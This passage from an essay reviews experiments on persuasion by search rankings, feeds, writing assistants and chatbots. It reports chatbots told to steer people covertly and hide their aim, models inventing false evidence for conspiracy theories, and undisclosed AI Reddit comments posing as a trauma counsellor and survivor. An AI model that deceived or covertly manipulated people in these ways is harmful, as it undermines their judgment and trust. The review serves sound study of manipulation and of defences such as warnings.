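In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether people trust whatever comes first, treating a ranking as a recommendation. To do this, they separated the order of results from the selection. They pointed out that in earlier experiments the first page contained mostly one side's articles, so people who read only that page got a one-sided selection as well as a biased order. Their own participants, who had mild opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist, saw ten results, five for and five against, and only the order varied.

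Opinions changed by about the same amount whichever side came first. An analysis that Draws and colleagues had not planned in advance suggested that people instead moved towards the view that most of the articles they read supported. Similarly, in the experiment in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the bias of a ranking helped predict how far opinions moved only when people clicked through to the articles.

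A biased ranking probably persuades people mainly through the articles it leads them to read. Each article may argue its case openly, and a reader can check its claims against what she knows, but she can't easily judge how typical it is. If she reads four reviews of a vacuum cleaner and all four complain about the filter, she reasonably concludes that the filter is bad, without knowing that twenty more favourable reviews were on the fourth page. The ranking bypasses her vigilance only in a narrow sense, because she still evaluates each review and misses only how they were selected.

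That may also explain why noticing the bias didn't protect people, since someone who suspects that the results are one-sided has still read only one side. Among the 120 participants in the Australian experiment who showed awareness of the bias, the relative increase was 45.0%, compared with 36.3% for the rest. The groups were too unequal in size to conclude that awareness made people more suggestible.

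### Social media feeds

A social media feed also selects what people read, but they return to it every day and seldom have a question in mind. Researchers have had trouble showing that this selection changes political views. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the usual algorithm with a chronological feed changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

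In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They were also about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. They did not change which party they identified with, or come to dislike the other party more.

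People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the opposite direction. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and shown fewer posts from news organisations, and users had responded by following conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off. Experiments that only turn an algorithm off, as the Facebook and Instagram ones did, can therefore miss the influence it has already had on whom people follow.

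*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that altered people's X feeds without the platform's help. A browser extension used an LLM to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up or down. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people used the altered feeds. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

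Participants in both X experiments had agreed to use a particular setting or extension, so the results don't show how many people would have noticed an unannounced change. They do show that rearranging what other users had already said was enough to produce the shift, without anyone writing a new post or addressing an argument to the participants.

As with automated message testing, nobody has to intend the result. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) argues that an algorithm's behaviour can count as manipulation even if the algorithm has no intentions and its engineer never aimed to manipulate anyone. In its example, an engineer tells an algorithm to show people the videos they will watch for longest, and the algorithm settles on propaganda calling for insurrection, which some viewers like and others watch in horror. To count as manipulation, the influence must tend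 to bypass people's rational decision-making, and that tendency must be part of the reason the behaviour exists. The algorithm meets the second condition because it shows the propaganda to keep people watching. A stranger in a restaurant who happens to look like someone's former drinking partner may set off a craving for alcohol, but this isn't manipulation, since that effect is not why the stranger looks that way.

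### Writing assistants

With a writing assistant, people produce the persuasive text themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favoured one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to say afterwards that they agreed with it. Most did not notice that the suggestions were slanted.

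The experiment did not show whether the same would happen with weightier subjects, or whether people had changed their views simply because they read new arguments. A later paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of the slant. The assistant influenced people more than the same kind of suggestions presented as ordinary text.

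That last comparison suggests that the act of writing with the assistant influences beliefs, beyond the information the assistant supplies. One possible explanation is that a person who accepts half a sentence and completes it comes to regard the argument as her own. She would then not scrutinise it as she would a claim from someone else.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant might be biased. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. But people gave their opinions soon after writing, so these experiments can't show whether the shift would last a week.

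### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The strongest evidence against the fifth premise comes from a field experiment with a chatbot that people used in their ordinary lives. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
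- another, the control group, used the same chatbot without these instructions
- the last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation

After eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 of a standard deviation, and the single open conversation by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers, or about 0.9 and 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. The open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the large British study of chatbots described earlier, so the participants weren't unusually hard to persuade.

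The timing somewhat favours the open conversation because it came at the end, whereas an argument the covert chatbot made in the second week had six weeks to fade.

Eight weeks is also the length of the treatment rather than the dose. The chatbot waited for people to raise the subject, and few people discuss the same economic policy with a chatbot every day. The result is an average over everyone in the group:

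average effect = share of people who raised the subject × average effect on those people

Suppose the average shift was 1 percentage point. That could mean that one person in ten raised the subject and those people moved by 10 points, or that nine in ten raised it and moved by about 1 point. In the first case, covert arguments work well but the chatbot rarely has an opportunity to make them. In the second, they hardly work at all. The average is the right figure for estimating how much harm such a chatbot would do to an election, since real users would also bring up politics only when they felt like it. But it isn't enough to show whether covert arguments get past people's defences.

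The experiment rules out a powerful covert effect under these conditions, but a weak one is still possible. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be roughly 0.085 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions, and the true effect of covert persuasion could lie between about −0.05 and 0.12. The upper end is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

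It also tested one kind of covert persuasion, arguing against a view the person already held. An operator might do better with people who had no view, like those in the search experiments. The operator could also have the chatbot bring up the subject itself, which would expose people to more persuasion but make it easier to notice.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. By contrast, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, from research on biased online content, holds that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can cause increasingly large shifts. The two positions are compatible if the hard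 part is getting people to see the content repeatedly. Researchers can ensure that participants do, but a chatbot can't if it has to wait for people to talk to it.

### Covert steering when someone has to choose

Chatbots have done much better at covertly steering choices. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, Salvi and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to promote the sponsored titles and hide its intentions. Of the people who used it, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

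However, the instruction to be subtle made the chatbot less persuasive. Without it, the chatbot had persuaded 61.2%. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't praise a book as warmly or mention it as often, which makes it less persuasive. The need to avoid suspicion may also have weakened the eight weeks of covert political argument.

Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar instead of the book and repeated the offer after revealing which titles had been sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Some people evidently felt manipulated, but most of those who had wanted the book still did.

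This setting differed from everyday chatbot use in several ways that helped the persuader. Everyone encountered the promotion because they had all come to choose a book. They had to pick from titles the chatbot described, and probably few had a settled opinion about most of them.

Chatbots can also lead people to make worse choices. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly the better investment. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised it by over 20 points. People could see which fund the chatbot promoted, so its influence was not fully covert, but many failed to notice when its advice was wrong.

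A slight, unintended slant in a chatbot's otherwise informative answers seems to affect political opinions much less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether people who talked to a model for information moved towards its political position. It found no detectable effect, and its estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People did move when the researchers told the model to argue for a side.

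### The undisclosed commenters on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The attempts to persuade were therefore open, but none of the comments disclosed that an AI had written them. People whose views change can award the commenter a "delta", which the researchers used to measure success. Gülen (2025) reported in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* that the AI comments changed minds more often than human ones did.

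*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes what happened next. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken down, and the study's leader received a formal warning. The objections came too late to stop anything except publication, though the experiment is often described as discontinued.

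The users had agreed to be argued with, but not by software or for research, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed automation. The researchers had also used other AI models to infer people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. Some comments claimed false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a trauma survivor. Many people post about trauma because it has affected them, and some may have confided in a person who did not exist. Users also objected on scientific grounds that the researchers could not be sure everyone who replied was human.

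Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, using an LLM to label them and people to check samples of the labels. About 43% of the comments claimed some personal identity or experience. Three-quarters referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and nearly two-thirds appealed to first-hand experience. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments did neither. However, those studies used different discussions, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

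The analysis shows what the comments contained but not which features changed anyone's mind. The archive doesn't record which model wrote a comment or whether it drew on personal data. Some conclusions also go beyond what the counts support. Jaidka and Ahmed name confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as one of the most common weaknesses the comments exploited, but their table records it in 24.4% of comments, behind four other categories.

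The false identities matter most to the argument about human defences. Burtell and Woodside expected AI to be less persuasive because it lacks first-hand experience, but this applies only if people know they are talking to an AI. Readers can normally give some weight to a stranger's account of working in a hospital, but here the account was false and nothing in the text revealed that. The Reddit comments mixed rational persuasion with manipulation, and a delta doesn't show which of the two changed the reader's mind.

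### Which channels make covert influence strong

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which political advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot's effect on a policy question was about the same size, at 1 point. On this evidence, a covertly persuasive chatbot is subtler than a campaign advertisement, as the fifth premise holds, but no more effective.

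Covert influence was much stronger in the search and book experiments, where people wanted an answer, had no firm view, and got most of their information from the software that was steering them. It was weaker where people already had opinions or the subject seldom arose, as with Indian voters in the middle of a campaign or people chatting to an assistant about whatever was on their minds. Feeds fall in between, since they shift attitudes only slightly but people are exposed to them far more often. The strength of covert influence therefore depends mostly on the channel, more than on any general human weakness for it.

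A weak effect can matter if it reaches enough people, as with the messages that encouraged Facebook users to vote. Suppose 40 million voters use the same chatbot and half of them disagree with its operator about a policy. Persuading 1% of that half would change 200,000 minds. A television campaign could change as many, but everyone would see it, and opponents could pay for a reply. Epstein and Li argue that search results lack both safeguards. One company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, so nobody can counter a bias in its results with an opposing one, and the results disappear when the user closes the page. They propose permanent monitoring systems that would record what people see. Without such records, a shift large enough to change an election might leave too little evidence to show that it had happened.

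## Why do openly persuasive chatbots change people's minds?

In the eight-week experiment, one open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as weeks of covert argument. People could see that the chatbot was arguing with them and could be on their guard, so it probably didn't bypass their defences altogether. DiGiuseppe and Robison made a chatbot less persuasive by telling people it was biased, so those defences clearly still have some effect. People may have changed their minds because they heard good evidence. But they may also have mistaken the chatbot's command of detail for a sign that it was right, or heard more claims than they had time to check.

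### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions. They used an LLM to count and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its counts and ratings were reasonable.

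The study compared these conversations with either no persuasion or a short AI-written message. It included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether chatbots are more persuasive than people.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points out of 100. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models scored without it. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from this method.

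A chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Chatbots told to draw out the person's views at length before arguing were less persuasive than those told simply to persuade.

Most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also raised their information density, the number of checkable claims they made in a conversation. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the whole study. But the researchers varied the instructions rather than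 the number of claims, so part of the gain could come from something else that also changed, such as reply length.

### More claims, less accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructing the newer version to use facts cut that share from 78% to 62%.

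The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

A person who talked to the most persuasive combination would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims rather than one. But these claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots told to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones.

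### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with human persuaders, using data from 18,978 conversations. In its first three experiments, AI models and people argued for the same British policies by text, and participants were not told which kind of persuader they had. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

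| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed opinions, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

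The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only matched the coached debaters. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and after adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and the AI. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from a technique that people lack.

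In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

Slowing the AI down gave people fewer claims to consider and more time to think about each one. The result could mean that people respond to evidence, and the slower AI supplied less of it, or that they resist persuasion better when they have time to question what they hear.

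### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed parts of a persuasive conversation one at a time to find out which ones matter. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
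| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It averaged less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

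In a second experiment, with a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic. The back-and-forth may therefore help a little, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

Trust in AI doesn't explain the effect either. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even people with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points more than the control group.

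The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller effects from the other changes. The version without facts also lacked sources and precise detail, so it is hard to say exactly what mattered.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also argue, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, that forbidding an LLM to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. They instead tested whether asking for more facts makes an LLM more persuasive, using the same instruction as the large British study. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, the instruction made no overall difference. It helped Claude and Grok a little but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

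These findings are compatible if facts help persuade people only up to a point. In the second experiment, GPT-5 and rival chatbots wrote about 750 words in a typical conversation, so they may have given plenty of reasons even without the instruction. Asking for more reasons may then have crowded out something useful. GPT-5 with simple instructions was unusually likely to suggest actions such as phoning a politician, and opinions changed more in conversations that included such suggestions. However, a chatbot may also be more likely to suggest action to someone it has already persuaded.

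### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

If people change their minds because of evidence, it should be harder for a chatbot to persuade them of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. One participant initially saw a 49% chance that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, that estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

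That case was extreme, but on average most models could persuade people in either direction:

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
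| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

A fifth company model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories, but not when arguing against them. This was partly because it didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Even when it did, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's.

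Accuracy therefore mattered here, although making up information hadn't helped the chatbot in the British study. The subjects may explain the difference. A question such as whether to raise a tax has real evidence on both sides, so a persuader has little need to invent any. About 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, so there were few good facts to support them.

### Can listeners tell true facts from invented ones?

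People seem to be bad at this. In the table, nearly nine in ten of Gemini's claims were false, yet people still moved 16 points towards the theory. In the two GPT-4o experiments without the accuracy instruction, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against.

In the contest with human persuaders, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

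This isn't surprising, since few people know enough about aircraft exhaust to reject an invented measurement of it. They could look it up, but the conversations lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean one every 23 seconds.

Checking each claim wouldn't always help, because a chatbot can also mislead with true ones. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of conspiracy theories were persuasive. Suppose there are 40 true facts about a proposed bypass, 20 in favour and 20 against, and a chatbot presents 12 in favour. A listener who remembers that the chatbot chose which facts to present learns only that at least 12 facts favour the bypass. One who forgets this would think the case overwhelming, because 12 facts picked at random would all be in favour only about one time in 44,000.

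The truth still had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. In the first one, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After people learned which claims were false, their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most about 9 points, which could be chance. This fits Hugo Mercier's distinction between beliefs that guide action and beliefs that have few consequences, since someone who posts a false story risks looking foolish. However, nobody in the experiment published a post.

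### Good reasons or too many claims?

Mercier would probably see most of this as vigilance responding to good arguments. On this reading, the chatbot supplied reasons that people hadn't heard, and they gave those reasons some weight. That explains why removing the facts mattered so much, why a single message worked nearly as well as a conversation, and why people changed their minds back after a correction. They accepted invented facts because they knew nothing that contradicted them.

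On the overload reading, people would have rejected more of the claims if they had had time. This explains why the AI lost its lead when it had to write slowly and briefly. Costello and colleagues count their short replies as evidence against overload, because halving the length of the conversation didn't weaken the effect. But this is weaker evidence than it seems. The short replies cut the number of claims only from about 26 to 18. In the contest with debaters, cutting claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the loss depends on the ratio between the two numbers, the short replies should have cost

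4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points

An experiment that can detect only differences of 6 or 7 points would almost certainly miss that.

The number of claims a chatbot makes could also persuade people. Someone who can produce 37 facts in a quarter of an hour usually knows the subject well, so listeners may take the quantity as a sign of expertise without weighing each fact. This would be a mistake with an LLM, which can produce as many about almost anything.

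*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that its data can't separate these possibilities. Two further experiments could help:

| Change to the conversation | If people weigh reasons | If quantity is a cue | If people are overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claims, but more time to consider each one | Little change | Little change | Weaker effect |
| Same number of claims, but half of them irrelevant | Weaker effect | Little change | Little change |

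The evidence so far favours the view that people weigh a chatbot's reasons but mostly have to trust the facts behind them. Overload probably adds to the effect by making those facts harder to check. This supports the weak version of the argument about software and human defences, because people believe some chatbots more than their accuracy warrants. It gives less support to the strong version, because a chatbot's power to persuade depends partly on having plausible things to say.

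### Doubt may be easier to create than confidence

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests another limit. In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident.

The conspiracy experiments seem to contradict this, but their participants started out unsure. People who already hold a political view have probably heard the main arguments for it, so a chatbot has less to add. They may also have rated their confidence so high that it had little room to rise.

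Not every openly persuasive chatbot changes people's minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics with an opinionated LLM. Their opinions hardly changed, while the LLM's moved towards theirs. A chatbot that concedes so easily may not argue its case strongly, though the experiment was also small.

### How long the effects last

Most effects on political opinions fade. In the contest with human persuaders, the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

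The AI's effect faded no faster than that of the slower human persuaders. This is weak evidence against the idea that the AI succeeded mainly by overwhelming people, because attitudes that people change without much thought tend to fade faster.

Conspiracy beliefs seem to return more slowly. Costello and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the reduction in belief was largely unchanged two months later. This may be because someone who stops believing that the moon landing was fake seldom hears about it again, whereas someone who changes her mind about immigration keeps hearing arguments from both sides.

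Facts may change people's minds during a conversation without being what makes the change last. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis on conversations with AI, reports that only arguments told as stories still had an effect after seven weeks. People who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference.

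### Would people sit through it?

In almost all these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to talk to a chatbot about it. A political campaign would first have to persuade people to start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to do this by running advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered $1 for a chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

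They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that advertisements would keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life and that the chatbot would keep all of its own. The experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements. With that figure, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

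The models in those experiments were only about as persuasive as campaign videos, but newer ones do better. In the first experiment that Chen and colleagues reported in 2026, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots' effect was about 50% larger, which wouldn't make up for losing 99% of the audience. The videos also lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots had people's attention for much longer.

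The cost would fall if people were already talking to the chatbot for other reasons, as hundreds of millions now do each week, because the operator would not need to advertise for an audience. The operator would still have to get people talking about politics.

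## Do people resist once they know the software is trying to persuade them?

In most experiments on openly persuasive chatbots, people could see that the chatbot was arguing for something, but nobody told them that its operator had instructed it to change their minds. If people can resist this kind of persuasion and failed to only because they didn't know about the instruction, telling them should make them harder to persuade.

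Psychologists tested such warnings long before chatbots existed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites work from the 1970s and 1990s in which telling people that a message was meant to persuade them made them harder to persuade and less willing to engage. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn published in 2003 as evidence that people resist when they recognise the intention. According to reactance theory, people also resist more when they care more about the freedom under threat, so a warning might make a voter more resistant to persuasion about immigration than about which e-book to choose.

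### Labels that only identify the AI

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its instructions, taken from the large British study described earlier, were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

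A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with an "AI generated" badge. The card explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person. The rest saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its goal. During the conversation, a banner repeated the main point of each card. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

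| Notice | Average shift towards the policy | People who openly disagreed during the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than 2 points in either direction. One reason is that people could tell without it. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

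But labels can also fail when they do tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written every message. The researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust. Older people also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

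Labels matter more for images than for written arguments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, while the soundness of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label should also matter when part of the evidence is that a person wrote the text, as with the Reddit comments that claimed to come from a trauma survivor.

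### Warnings about the aim

When people also learned the chatbot's aim and instructions, its effect fell by about half. The estimated effect of this notice was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw it reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more often, and they felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot than people who saw only the label. But they weren't detectably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Like the people DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about political bias, they resisted by arguing. This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, which usually involves anger.

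Orchinik and Rand found that a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without describing that particular chatbot. Their general warning explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

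The reduction was only 1.8 points out of 100 in the housing experiment and about 3 in the other. Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell whether people who were warned reacted to the chatbot's aim, its method or its order to hide the aim. Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't mention such an order and still had a similar proportional effect. Both successful warnings gave people a reason to think about motives, whereas the AI label did not.

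### What the remaining half may mean

The halving of the effect confirms that people's defences can work against persuasion by software. Some of a chatbot's usual effect therefore bypasses those defences, because it depends on people not thinking about why the chatbot is arguing. The remaining effect is harder to interpret.

Some of the shift may not be due to persuasion. Neither paper compared the conversations with an unrelated chat, so the shifts include any change that would have happened anyway. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against people's initial answers, and people who happen to give an extreme answer at first tend to give a milder one the second time. Suppose people move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, but 2 of those points would have occurred without any persuasion. The warning then removes 4 of the 6 points due to persuasion, or two-thirds.

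About 21% of those who saw the full notice in the British experiment didn't correctly recall its statement of intent afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice cut the shift by 8.6 points among people who could recall it, assuming it had no effect on the others, compared with about 6.7 points for the whole group.

The remaining effect could be a reasonable response to evidence, since a source with a motive can still give true information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had an LLM check 12,681 claims from the conversations in their study, and it rated 95.7% as accurate. People who distrusted the chatbot's motives but accepted sound facts should still have changed their views.

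The people who saw the notice may also have changed their opinions more than they should have. As with biased search results, people can know that information is one-sided without knowing the other side or which claims to doubt. And the halving could overstate how much the notice protected them, because someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change her opinion may be reluctant to admit that it did.

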